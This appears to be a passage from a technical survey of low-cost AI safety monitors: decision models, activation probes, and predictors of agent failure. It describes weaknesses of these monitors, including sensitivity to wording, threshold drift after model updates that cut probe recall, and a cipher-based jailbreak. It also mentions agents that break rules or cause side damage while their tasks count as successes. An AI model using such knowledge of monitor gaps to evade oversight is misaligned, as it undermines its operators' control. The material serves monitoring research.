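The students described so far apply a policy fixed in training. In autumn 2026, companies began selling fast models that answer any question that has a fixed set of possible answers. A developer sends a text, a question such as whether the text asks for help with a crime, and the permitted answers. The model returns only a probability for each answer. TypeSafe, a start-up, released the first of these "decision models", Jev, in mid-September. About ten companies, including OpenAI and AWS, followed within weeks, according to *Decision model benchmark* (Bennett, 2026).

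Vendors already see these models as candidates for monitoring. TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, lists checking prompts, reasoning and outputs among Jev's uses. Cyril (2026), in *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails*, compares Jev with the guardrails of the software company Red Hat on safety performance, cost and latency. Jev's price is low enough for monitoring. It costs $42 per billion tokens, or $42 to check a million conversations of 1,000 tokens each, and it answers within half a second.

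TypeSafe has disclosed little about how it trained Jev. Almeida calls the method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions and says its goal is to produce probabilities that accurately reflect the model's uncertainty. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) notes that the company released no weights, public benchmark scores or model card, which usually describes how a model was built and tested. According to Jev's documentation, the model can't count, compare dates or do arithmetic, so it is unsuitable for any policy that depends on, for example, working out a user's age from a birth date.

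Microsoft has been more open about its starting point. *Microsoft-Decision-1* (Srivastava, 2026) describes how the company further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open Chinese model, to score all the options in a single pass. In Microsoft's tests, the resulting model was 35 times as fast as GPT-6 Sol. The successor that Microsoft (2026) released in November is based on Gemma 4 26B A4 and also accepts images.

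Rankings of these models depend heavily on who does the testing. According to an October 2026 post on the Korean PyTorch forum, Microsoft-Decision-1 came first on the 36 benchmarks that Microsoft chose, with 83.5% accuracy to Jev's 82.3%. The post also reports that it came seventh of 14, well behind Jev, on JevBench, an independent leaderboard.

Bennett, who works for a company that sells evaluation tools, compared eight decision models on detecting made-up facts, grading AI answers and choosing an agent's tools. The leaders were close in accuracy, but most of the eight changed their answers when he phrased the question the wrong way. An operator who rewords a monitor's policy for clarity may therefore also change the monitor's verdicts. *Microsoft’s new model helps AI agents judge their next move* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft advises developers to check the model and its thresholds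 on examples from their own use.

Like the student, a decision model can monitor any vendor's model without access to its activations. But Jev and Microsoft-Decision-1 run on their vendors' servers, so every monitored conversation must be sent there, and the operator cannot retrain the decision model or freeze a copy for an auditor. Developers who need that control can use decision models with downloadable weights, such as Kev, an open imitation of Jev, or Liquid AI's d1-3B.

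### When the policy changes

An operator can change a decision model's policy by rewriting its question, but the policy of a student like HarmAug's is fixed in its parameters. If a medical service decides to allow questions about overdoses, the student will keep flagging them until somebody retrains it. It also needs retraining to handle an attack that appears after it was trained. This is the main objection to fixed students, and it applies even to a student that copies its teacher perfectly.

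Supporters reply that a small model is quick to retrain. Lee and colleagues tested this with CipherChat, an attack that hides harmful text in character codes. At first both the student and its teacher failed to detect it, with AUPRCs below 0.5. The researchers then trained each model for 200 steps on a mixture of CipherChat examples and the original data, which they included to keep the models from forgetting what they had learned. The student's AUPRC rose above 0.9 on the attack and stayed above 0.8 on WildGuardMix. The teacher took about twice as long to train and still did badly.

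The result is encouraging but narrow, because the CipherChat set contains only 25 examples, all in the same code. The experiment shows that a student can quickly learn to detect a trick its developers already know, but it gives no reason to expect the student to detect a new code.

A new policy takes more work because the old labels may be wrong under it, but relabeling takes little compute. HarmAug's 100,000 instructions make 300,000 examples. Llama Guard could relabel them all in about three hours on one chip, assuming 200 tokens per example and the speed in the cost table. But Llama Guard would apply its own policy, so the operator first needs a teacher that can apply the new one. CipherChat raised a similar problem because the teacher was no better than the student at detecting the attack, so the correct labels had to come from elsewhere.

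ADRAG's operators can make small changes without retraining. They add a case to the store once enough people and grading models agree on its label, and the system retrieves it for the next similar query. For threats that haven't yet appeared in real traffic, a language model writes examples from the text of the policy. Adding cases suits exceptions such as song titles. A broader policy change would make the store conflict with the student's training, so Guo and colleagues keep distilling the student as the store grows. Other developers avoid the problem by keeping a larger model available, either a guard that reads the policy at run time or, as in SafeRoute, one that receives only the hard cases.

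## The case for reading the monitored model's own activations

A text classifier has to work out what a conversation means, even though the monitored model, which has many times more parameters, has just done the same work. Advocates of probes want to reuse that work by reading the model's activations. A model can't carry out a request without processing what it asks for, so if an attacker writes in a code that a small classifier can't read, the decoded meaning should still be somewhere in the activations. A large model also has more background knowledge than a small student, so it is more likely to recognise an alarming phrase as a song title. The probe only has to learn where in the activations the answer lies, which takes very little computation.

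Leading developers already use probes this way. OpenAI uses them as the first level of monitoring for its internal traffic, and Google DeepMind's research on probes informed the probes that guard Gemini. Anthropic has published the most detail about how it trains a probe.

### The linear probe

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, usually several thousand, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the numbers using information from earlier tokens, and the updated numbers are that layer's activations for the token. The activations at the end of a prompt can therefore reflect the whole prompt.

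The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

q = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b)

Here h₁ to h_d are the activations, and σ converts the logit to a probability, as it does in a student classifier. To train the probe, a developer runs labelled texts through the monitored model, collects the activations and adjusts the weights w and the constant b to minimise the cross-entropy, leaving the monitored model unchanged.

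A linear probe works only if a flat boundary in the model's activations already separates most harmful texts from most harmless ones, which is often the case. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts from the activations of a range of small open models, using 3,200 labelled prompts for each probe. The probes had AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99 on test prompts.

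### How Anthropic trained a probe for Claude

Cunningham and colleagues had a harder task because their monitor has to score a reply while the model is still writing it. At every token, their probe reads the activations of all of Claude Sonnet 4's layers, joined into one long list. Many other probes read only a single layer.

The teacher was a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 itself. It gave each training exchange (a prompt and its reply) one soft label. The researchers used about a quarter of the exchanges they had, because more did not improve the probe. They recomputed the activations during training instead of storing them, because saving and loading that much data was far slower than running the model again.

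Probes trained on hard labels did about as well as probes trained on a large classifier's soft labels. Anthropic already had hard labels because it generates its training exchanges from a written set of rules, so it did not need to distill from the classifier. A developer who has only unlabelled text would still need a teacher model to label it.

A probe that scores each token separately will sometimes give a single word an extreme score. The researchers dampened these outliers by averaging each token's logit with those of the 15 tokens before it. If fifteen tokens have a logit of −2 and one has a logit of 20, the average is about −0.6, which is still on the harmless side. Harmful content, by contrast, should raise the scores of many tokens in a row. In use, the probe instead keeps a running average that gives older tokens gradually less weight, because this requires storing only one number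 between tokens.

### One label for a whole conversation

The labels also cause a problem, because ordinary training applies the label of the whole exchange to every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same innocent chemistry question, but only one goes on to discuss making a weapon. The teacher labels that one harmful and the other harmless. The activations over the shared opening are identical, because a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The monitor is therefore trained to give the same opening a probability of 1 in one case and 0 in the other, and the best compromise is 0.5. That is too high for an innocent question when a single alarm cuts off the reply.

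Cunningham and colleagues get around this by giving the tokens different weights in the loss. Let z_t be the averaged logit at token t, c the label of the exchange, and CE the cross-entropy. Then

loss = Σ a_t × CE(c, σ(z_t))

a_t = e^(z_t/τ) / Σ e^(z_s/τ)

where each sum runs over all the tokens in the exchange. The weights a_t add up to 1, and the tokens with the highest scores for harm get most of the total. The constant τ controls how unequal the weights are. As it approaches zero, only the highest-scoring token counts, and when it is very large, all tokens count equally. The researchers set it to 1.

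A toy exchange of three tokens, with averaged logits of −4, −4 and 3, shows the effect.

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the probe's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.69 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

The third token gets 99.8% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the probe is right to give low scores during the opening and a high one when the harm appears. The unequal weights hardly penalize the probe for the low scores, while equal weights would penalize it heavily. If the exchange is harmless, the high score on the third token is a false alarm, and the unequal weights make it dominate the loss. Equal weights would average it with the two correct scores, which would reduce the penalty, and the reduction would be much larger in a real exchange with hundreds of tokens.

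The researchers also tried the more obvious method of using the highest score so far as the prediction for the whole exchange. This matches how a monitor works in use, since one alarm stops the rest of the exchange. But each training update then adjusts the probe through only one token, which can make training difficult, and the resulting probe did worse.

### What the probe achieves and what it costs

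Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people it had recruited to attack its safeguards tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of them had contributed to the training data. It compared the probe with two separate classifiers, one fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other from a model about a third of that size. It set each monitor's threshold so that the monitor refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs.

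About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe, fewer than against the smaller classifier and slightly more than against the Haiku one. Reading fewer layers made the probe worse. A probe with neither the averaging nor the unequal weights let the most attacks through. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best. Averaging over windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens also reduced performance.

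These results are strong for such a simple method, though some features of the test favored all three monitors. The exchanges were recorded, so nobody was adapting an attack to the probe. The researchers cut the exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, and other probes have had trouble with long inputs. They also counted an attack as stopped if the monitor raised an alarm at any point in the reply, which they acknowledge may understate the attack success rate.

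The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Equal refusal rates on WildChat don't reflect this difference because most people in that collection aren't asking about laboratory work. A university using the probe might get a very different false-positive rate from a company using it for customer service.

The cost is where probes have no rival. A linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, so a probe that reads L layers of d numbers each takes 2 × L × d operations per token. Cunningham and colleagues work this out for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, assuming 46 layers of 4,096 numbers. The answer is about 377,000 operations, against about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, or over 20,000 times as many. (The released model has 62 layers of 5,376 numbers, which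 would make it about 667,000. The separate classifier would still need some 12,000 times as much.)

Probes also seem to make different mistakes from text classifiers. On the recorded attacks, the probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less in how they ranked cases than the two text classifiers did, even though all three had learned from the same kind of data. Averaging the logits of the probe and the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than the two text classifiers did together. The researchers chose the best mixture for each pair on the test exchanges, which somewhat inflates the results for all the combinations, but an equal mixture was nearly as good. Anthropic's production system uses this kind of combination. The probe screens everything, and then the probe and a larger classifier decide doubtful cases together.

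### Other things a probe can read

Some probes replace a procedure instead of a teacher model. One way to tell whether a language model is making up an answer is to ask it the same question several times, group the answers by meaning and calculate the entropy of the groups, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. This "semantic entropy" is zero if every answer means the same thing, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if the answers split evenly between two cities. Generating the extra answers multiplies the computation needed. In 2024 Jannik Kossen and colleagues at Oxford trained linear probes to predict from the activations of a single run whether the semantic entropy would be high. The operator uses the repeated answers to label the training data, and afterwards needs only the probe.

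In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), Alex McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise a broader category, conversations that might lead to significant harm. Although the training data was synthetic and the test data came from real use, the probes reached an average AUROC above 0.91, according to a workshop version of the work. That was comparable to medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the same task, and the probes used about a millionth of the computation. Because these probes score a finished text as a whole, they avoid the labelling problem that Anthropic had to solve for its streaming probe.

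If the model already has the knowledge, an operator could also ask it directly. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, compared asking the model with probing its activations, using a version of GPT-4o at OpenAI. Their tasks included spotting harassment and violence in 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand, and telling correct answers to factual questions from wrong ones. Asking was a reasonable choice when computation wasn't scarce, and it needed no labelled examples, but probes did substantially better when there were enough of them to train on. The model's activations evidently contain information that its yes-or-no answer leaves out.

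Their preferred method, prompted probing, combines the two. An operator adds a question to the end of the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and trains a probe on the activations at that point. This needed fewer labelled examples than an ordinary probe and generalised well. An ordinary probe adds almost no computation, but with prompted probing the model has to process the passage again with the question attached. The extra computation per question is smaller when there are many questions, because the model can process the passage once and reuse that work for each one.

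When even one extra reading would take too much compute, Tillman and Mossing recommend a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses the activations using a large dictionary of features. Theirs has about 512,000 features, and only 64 are active for any token during training. The probe uses each feature's highest value anywhere in the passage. In their tests, this method beat a probe on the raw activations, although other researchers have found little or no benefit from such dictionaries in many settings.

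The case for probes depends on having to check every conversation, so they are less attractive when volume is low. Josh Engels, who helped develop Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini, writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that a language model is usually a better choice than a probe for classification, though probes are better in some situations. For a few thousand conversations, a prompted judge takes minutes to set up and costs little to run.

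### A probe belongs to one model

To use a probe, an operator needs the monitored model's activations. The model's developer has them, and so does anyone running an open model on their own machines. A company that rents a model from a supplier can't use a probe unless the supplier offers one, and an outside auditor can't test a probe without running the model.

A probe's weights are also specific to the model whose activations it was trained on. Gemma 3's activation vectors differ in length from Gemma 2's, so a probe for one can't process the other's activations. But if an update leaves the length unchanged, the old probe keeps producing scores, and the software doesn't warn the operator if those scores are no longer meaningful.

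In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, and private personal data, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that look unsafe. Duan then applied twelve kinds of update to the models and ran the original probes on the updated models' activations. Some updates quantized the model, and others fine-tuned it by training a small set of added parameters.

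| Update | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 1.9% of cases | none |
| Fine-tuning | 43% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning a quantized model | 54% | 14% |

Quantization barely moves the activations, which is unsurprising because, unlike fine-tuning, it aims to keep the model's behaviour the same. How often a large drop occurs also depends on what the probe detects. Across all the updates, 57% of the cases for private data had a large drop, compared with 8% for the probes that separate unsafe requests from safe lookalikes.

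Retraining can repair most of the damage. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models typically recovered 98% of what the old ones had lost, so the information had survived and only its position had changed. Because the training texts keep their labels when the model changes, a developer who controls the release can run them through the new version and train a new probe before launch.

Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. The operator runs the same texts through both versions of the model and fits a map that approximates the old activations from the new ones, so the old probe can read them. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. However, both models were small, and the standard for success was fairly low, since a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70.

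However, AUROC does not account for the choice of threshold, and Shire and Kim show that a fixed threshold can give a very different false-positive rate after the model is updated. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and left it unchanged when they replaced the model with a later public version. In 11 of 18 tests, the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. Yet AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, and none of the 18 probes had gone stale by Duan's criteria.

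Many of those tests turned a pretrained model into a chat model, a bigger change than most operators would make to a model that already has a working monitor. Four tests are closer to ordinary practice because they replace one released chat model with the next.

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Recall before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% / 37% | 0.978 / 0.973 |
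| Llama 8B, 3 to 3.1 | 2.3 | 77% / 84% | 0.981 / 0.981 |
| Qwen 7B, 2 to 2.5 | 1.03 | 74% / 70% | 0.979 / 0.975 |
| Phi mini, 3 to 3.5 | 1.2 | 73% / 74% | 0.978 / 0.977 |

The Mistral update is the most worrying because the probe began missing nearly two thirds of harmful prompts, while an operator watching only for false alarms would have seen an improvement. The cause was mostly a shift in the scores. If an update lowers every score by the same amount, the ranking of cases and the AUROC stay the same, but far fewer cases reach the threshold. Changes in the average and spread of harmless prompts' scores accounted for most of the changes in false-positive rate that Shire and Kim measured.

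It is less clear why Duan found so much damage to the ranking while Shire and Kim found almost none. Shire and Kim's probes may have been more robust, because they trained on several times as many examples, averaged the activations over many tokens and picked the best layer for each model, while Duan read the last token at six fixed layers. The updates also differed between the two studies.

A shifted threshold is easy to correct. The operator keeps a set of harmless prompts, scores them with the updated model and picks the threshold that again flags 1% of them. In the nine tests where the threshold had moved most often, this brought the false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. An operator who repairs a probe with Duan's label-free map should still reset the threshold afterwards. Shire and Kim tried two ways of fitting such a map, and with one of them the false-positive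 rate at the old threshold was still off by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case.

Another option is to build probes that depend less on one version of the model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes probes that use how a text's activations relate to those of a fixed set of reference texts, called anchors. If an update shifts all activations in roughly the same way, these relations should change less than the activations themselves. Shire and Kim note that such probes lost less AUROC after updates to a Qwen model. AUROC doesn't depend on the probe's threshold, so an operator would still have to check how many harmless prompts the probe flags.

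## The case for predicting failure from recorded outcomes

A student classifier learns its teacher's mistakes as well as its correct judgements. Monitors for many agents can be trained without a teacher because the agents' runs end in a result that a program can check. A coding agent's patch passes or fails the project's tests, and a customer-service agent leaves the right or wrong entry in the database. An operator who keeps the logs and the results already has a labelled training set.

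A small model trained on these records can learn patterns that are unavailable to a general model, such as which error from a particular tool usually means that the agent won't recover. It doesn't need the agent's activations, so it works with any vendor's model. It can also raise an alarm partway through a run, while someone can still step in. Researchers in predictive process monitoring had already trained neural networks on companies' event logs to forecast how an unfinished business process would end. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does the same for language-model agents.

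### From one outcome to a label for every step

A run has only one outcome, but the monitor must give a score after every step. Huang and colleagues therefore label each step using a warning horizon, H. If a run fails after T steps, the label at step t is 1 when T − t ≤ H and 0 otherwise. Every step of a successful run is labeled 0.

In a failed run of 20 steps with a horizon of H = 3, steps 17 to 20 get a 1 and steps 1 to 16 get a 0, even if the agent made its fatal mistake at step 5. With an infinite horizon, all 20 steps get a 1. A short horizon therefore trains the monitor to detect that a run is about to fail, while an infinite one trains it to estimate whether the run will fail at all.

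### How PrefixGuard works

Logs from different agents have different formats, so the system first needs a parser. A small language model, gpt-5.4-nano, reads twelve sample steps from each benchmark and proposes how to sort their contents into seven fields, including the action, the tool, its arguments and the result. The developers then freeze the parser, and the monitor makes no language model calls after that.

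Each parsed step becomes a list of 4,096 numbers that record how often certain words and word pairs occur in it, with rare ones counting for more. A small network converts the list into probabilities over 16 or 32 types of event. The network learns whichever grouping of steps helps it predict failure, so nobody has to define the types in advance.

The event probabilities go into a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that keeps a short list of numbers as its memory of the run and updates it at every step:

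h_t = GRU(event probabilities at step t, h_{t−1})

r_t = σ(w · h_t + b)

Here h_t is the memory, which holds 16 or 32 numbers, and r_t is the risk of failure within H steps. Training minimises the cross-entropy between r_t and the labels, averaged within each run so that long runs don't dominate. Because of the memory, the same event can affect r_t differently at different times. For example, a repeated repair attempt may be harmless at first and a bad sign later.

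All of this takes very little computation. The largest part of the network has 4,096 × 128 weights, so scoring a step takes about a million operations. A guard model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token.

### What PrefixGuard achieves

Huang and colleagues tested the method on about 62,000 recorded runs from four benchmarks: WebArena (using websites), τ²-Bench (customer service), TerminalBench (command-line work) and SkillsBench (mixed tasks). They used 70% of the runs for training and 10% each for setting thresholds, choosing the best version of the network and testing. They trained a separate monitor for each of 24 combinations of benchmark and horizon.

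PrefixGuard had a higher AUPRC than every baseline in all 24 cases. The strongest baseline was a recurrent network whose only inputs at each step are the tool's name and status. Averaged over horizons, PrefixGuard's gain over this baseline ranged from 12.0 percentage points on TerminalBench to 21.9 on WebArena.

PrefixGuard's memory accounts for little of this gain. A simpler network that averages the word counts of all the steps so far, ignoring the order of the steps, did at least as well in 15 of the 24 combinations. The gain seems to come mostly from using the full text of each step.

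The researchers set each threshold by split-conformal calibration, aiming to raise an alarm on at most 10% of successful runs. At that setting, recall averaged over horizons ranged from 56.1% on WebArena to 93.0% on τ²-Bench. The table gives results for the shortest and longest horizons. Lead is the share of the run remaining when the alarm sounds, averaged over all failed runs. A failed run with no alarm counts as zero.

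| | Recall, H = 3 | Lead, H = 3 | Recall, H = ∞ | Lead, H = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 51% | 4% | 66% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench | 99.7% | 17% | 88% | 55% |
| SkillsBench | 74% | 6% | 70% | 56% |
| TerminalBench | 96% | 22% | 88% | 62% |

With a longer horizon, the monitor warns earlier, but on three of the four benchmarks it also misses more failures. Averaged over horizons, its lead, the share of the run left after a warning, ranged from 15% to 39%, compared with 3% to 12% for the baselines. WebArena runs average only nine steps, so a lead of 4% there is less than half a step. Judged by recall alone, a baseline that flags unusual counts of actions would have looked like the best monitor. It caught every failed run on three of the benchmarks, but with only 4% to 8% of the run left.

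The AUPRC figures also need careful interpretation because AUPRC rises with the share of positive cases. PrefixGuard's score of 0.56 on TerminalBench at H = 3, where only 7% of the test steps are positive, is arguably more impressive than its 0.95 on WebArena with an infinite horizon, where 80% are positive.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large model, did badly at the same job. The researchers gave it 200 unfinished runs from each benchmark and asked for the probability that each would fail within three steps. Its AUPRC was between 0.08 and 0.45, while PrefixGuard's was between 0.56 and 0.84. On SkillsBench, the large model did no better than random guessing.

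This comparison puts the large model at a disadvantage. To answer correctly, it had to predict when the run would end as well as how, and it had no examples of how long these agents usually run. PrefixGuard had learned that from thousands of runs. The result shows that records of a particular system are valuable, but it is weaker evidence of how well a large model can recognise when an agent is likely to fail.

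### A version that people can inspect

A GRU's memory is a list of numbers, so Huang and colleagues also build a finite-state version that lets an auditor trace a run on paper. It has a small set of states, each with a risk of failure, and a table that gives the next state for each type of event.

Construction starts with a tree of every sequence of events in the training data. The algorithm then merges two points in the tree if their failure rates are close enough and the points that follow them also match. For points reached n₁ and n₂ times, the largest difference allowed is

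1.36 × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)

Two states with 100 visits each can be merged if their failure rates differ by up to 27 percentage points, but with 10,000 visits each the limit falls to 2.7 points. The finished versions average between 5 and 32 states, depending on the benchmark and horizon, and keep 90.9% of the GRU's AUPRC.

In one example, two agents try to restore picture messaging on a customer's phone, and both runs begin with the same steps. One agent then checks the network mode and fixes the problem. The other repeats its repairs while the phone stays on 2G, and at step 13 of 20 its run enters a state with a 96.5% risk of failure. An investigator can use the path to find where the runs diverged and read the log to learn why.

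However, the 90.9% figure overstates how well the finite-state version works as an alarm. On SkillsBench at H = 3, its recall at the same false-alarm target was 39%, compared with 74% for the GRU. It has so few states that many successful runs pass through the riskiest one, and a threshold high enough to avoid flagging those runs may never be reached. On WebArena, the finite-state version could raise no alarms at all.

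The finite-state version also revealed a limit of learning from outcomes. The researchers combined it with five rules for a retail agent, such as not changing an order whose status no longer allows it. Of 265 runs that the benchmark counted as successful, 21 broke at least one rule, and in five of those the shop's software had not rejected the forbidden action. A predictor trained on the benchmark's results learns to treat all 21 as successes. Its labels are only as accurate as the check at the end of the run, which may not cover the steps the agent took.

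### Stopping runs early to save money

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses failure prediction to make benchmarks cheaper. Running a leading model through a set of agent tasks can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, so *EarlyEval* stops each run as soon as its result seems clear.

Their predictor uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The trees use hundreds of features, including how many files the agent has opened, how long ago it last ran a test and whether it is repeating itself. One set of trees predicts success and another predicts failure, and the run stops as soon as either set reaches a confidence threshold.

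In each test, EarlyEval predicted one agent's results after training only on data from the others. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs, it stopped about 35% of runs, with 95% accuracy, and saved 26% of the steps. Across the three benchmarks, it saved between 13% and 26% of the steps.

Of the two predictors, the failure predictor is the one that matters for monitoring, and it was also more reliable. At the recommended thresholds, 89% to 97% of the runs it stopped would have failed. The success predictor was right only 69% of the time on TerminalBench when it had not encountered the software around the model before.

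The trees also outperformed a language model with half a billion parameters fine-tuned to read the raw log. That model stopped 19% of runs with 91% accuracy. The trees take under a millisecond per step on an ordinary processor core.

These error rates are more acceptable for benchmarking, which is EarlyEval's purpose, than they would be for live monitoring. A benchmark score is an average, so wrong guesses in opposite directions partly cancel out, and each agent's score on SWE-bench Verified changed by only 1.1 percentage points on average. Averaging doesn't help a user whose run was stopped by mistake. Even for benchmarking, Shi and colleagues recommend full runs for any score that a developer intends to publish.

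### Waiting for the evidence

EarlyEval trains on every step of a failed run as a failure example, as PrefixGuard does with an infinite horizon. But most steps in a failed run are ordinary. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three large models rate each turn of failed dialogues and agent runs from five datasets for its relevance to the failure. Only 5% to 11% of turns got a high rating, and the first of them came, on average, between 59% and 84% of the way through. Human ratings of 50 runs showed the same pattern.

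The researchers therefore train a network to find the turns that matter, using only the final outcome as a label. It gives each turn k a risk s_k between 0 and 1 and a weight π_k, and predicts the outcome from the weighted average:

r = Σ π_k s_k

A few informative turns can determine the prediction, as with the similar weights in Anthropic's probe. The weights π_k depend on the complete run, so a second network learns to estimate them from the turns so far. The monitor then combines the strongest evidence from those turns with an ordinary prediction of the outcome.

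This raised the best accuracy achieved with a simple threshold on all five datasets. Accuracy rose from 69.5% to 81.3% on a set of customer-support conversations, but by only about 2 points on the two agent datasets.

The monitor must also decide how long to wait. Baidya and colleagues train a separate policy that maximises

α × accuracy − (1 − α) × delay

where α is a number that the operator can change at any time without retraining. A high value makes the policy wait for more evidence. A busy support desk might choose one to avoid false alarms, while an operator worried about irreversible mistakes might choose a lower one.

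They compared the small monitor with large models that estimate the chance of failure at every turn. These large models had carefully optimised prompts and recalibrated probabilities, and they did much better than the judge in the PrefixGuard study. Their best accuracy nearly matched the small monitor's on two datasets and beat it on a third, by 96.6% to 94.3%. The small monitor still had the better overall trade-off between accuracy and delay on all five datasets. It answered in 34 to 112 milliseconds, compared with about three to four seconds for GPT-5.2, and each check cost 1,100 to 3,700 times less.

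### Where the outcome isn't enough

A recorded failure doesn't show which step caused it. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a 7-billion-parameter monitor to raise an alarm at the decisive error, the first step whose correction could have saved the run. To get labels, they insert errors into successful runs and keep the runs that then fail. For runs that failed without an inserted error, several large models propose the decisive step and vote on it. The monitor locates errors more accurately than GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but part of its training again depends on labels from large models.

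Some harm appears only after the run has ended. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a computer's main version of Python to get a project working. The project runs and the task counts as a success, but other software that needed the old version breaks. The log has no label for this damage, so SAFEPRED uses a large language model to forecast the consequences.

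Before each action, this model writes a forecast of what the action will change immediately, how it may affect the task later and which safety policies it would violate. If the risk is too high, the agent receives advice and tries again. To distil a smaller version, Chen and colleagues collected 1,575 such forecasts from models including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max, and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 90% of them. The table shows how an agent based on GPT-4o performed on OS-Harm, a benchmark of computer tasks with safety risks.

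| Monitor | Tasks that complied with policy | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% |
| SAFEPRED with Qwen3-Max | 99% | 35% |
| SAFEPRED with the 8B student | 94% | 23% |

The student kept over half of the improvement in safety but almost none of the improvement in completed tasks. The paper's conclusion describes its safety as comparable to Qwen3-Max's, but the agent violated policy in 6% of tasks with the student and 1% with Qwen3-Max. Recognising a bad action may be easier to distil than suggesting a better one, though it is hard to be sure with so few training examples. The results may also overstate how well the student works, because its training examples and the test tasks both came from OS-Harm.

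The student was also slow. It still writes out a full forecast before every action, so its total time per task was only 9% lower than the Qwen3-Max version's, and both versions took over two and a half times as long as the agent alone. PrefixGuard takes much less compute because it outputs a single number, which it can learn from results that someone has checked.

### Has the predictor only learned which tasks are hard?

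Agents fail some tasks far more often than others, so a predictor could score very well by recognising the hard tasks, without learning anything about how a particular run was going. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two software bugs that the same agent attempted ten times each. The agent fixed the first bug nine times and the second only once. A predictor that gave every attempt at the first bug a 10% risk of failure and every attempt at the second a 90% risk, without looking at any of them, would have an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Among attempts at the same bug, its AUROC would be 0.50, the same as guessing.

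AUROC compares every failed run with every successful one. The researchers split these pairs according to whether both runs come from the same model on the same task:

pooled AUROC = w × same-task AUROC + (1 − w) × AUROC of all other pairs

where w is the share of same-task pairs. In the study's main datasets, w is below 0.001. Same-task AUROC could fall from perfect to worse than guessing, and the pooled figure would barely change.

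The researchers compared the two measures on large sets of repeated attempts. The first three rows below come from runs of the coding agent SWE-agent with three Llama models. The last two come from a different set of coding runs with a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder.

| Predictor | Pooled AUROC | Same-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only how often each model fails each task | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Trained on the first 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
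| Trained on the first 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Trained on the first 2 to 20 turns | 0.66 to 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.50 |
| EarlyEval, at the end of the run | up to 0.77 | below 0.58 |

EarlyEval reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything, but its same-task AUROC stayed between 0.45 and 0.52 through the first five steps. Linear probes on the activations of two open models did no better, averaging 0.51 on same-task pairs during the first ten turns, although the same activations revealed almost perfectly which software project the agent was working on.

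The signal gets stronger as a run goes on, which fits the finding by Baidya and colleagues that revealing turns come late. It is also weaker for more capable models. Across 17 models on another benchmark, same-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.50 for the two strongest. This may be because weak agents fail in more obvious ways, though the models differ in other respects too.

PrefixGuard wasn't among the systems tested, but the same objection applies to it. Every task in its test set also appears in its training set, so it could have learned which tasks usually fail. Using a short horizon only partly solves this problem. A monitor that could detect hard tasks and runs that were nearly over would score well at H = 3, even with no sign that the particular run was going wrong.

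But difficulty probably doesn't explain everything. In τ²-Bench, between 29% and 41% of model–task combinations, depending on the type of task, include both successes and failures. A monitor that used only difficulty would have to flag every run in such a combination or none of them. To catch 99.7% of failures, as PrefixGuard does at H = 3, it would probably have to flag far more than the 12% of successful runs that PrefixGuard flags. So PrefixGuard seems to detect something about the run itself, at least near the end. Huang and colleagues could check this by calculating same-task AUROC, since their TerminalBench data contains over 34,000 runs of only 89 tasks. They acknowledge they have not measured performance on new tasks or new agents.

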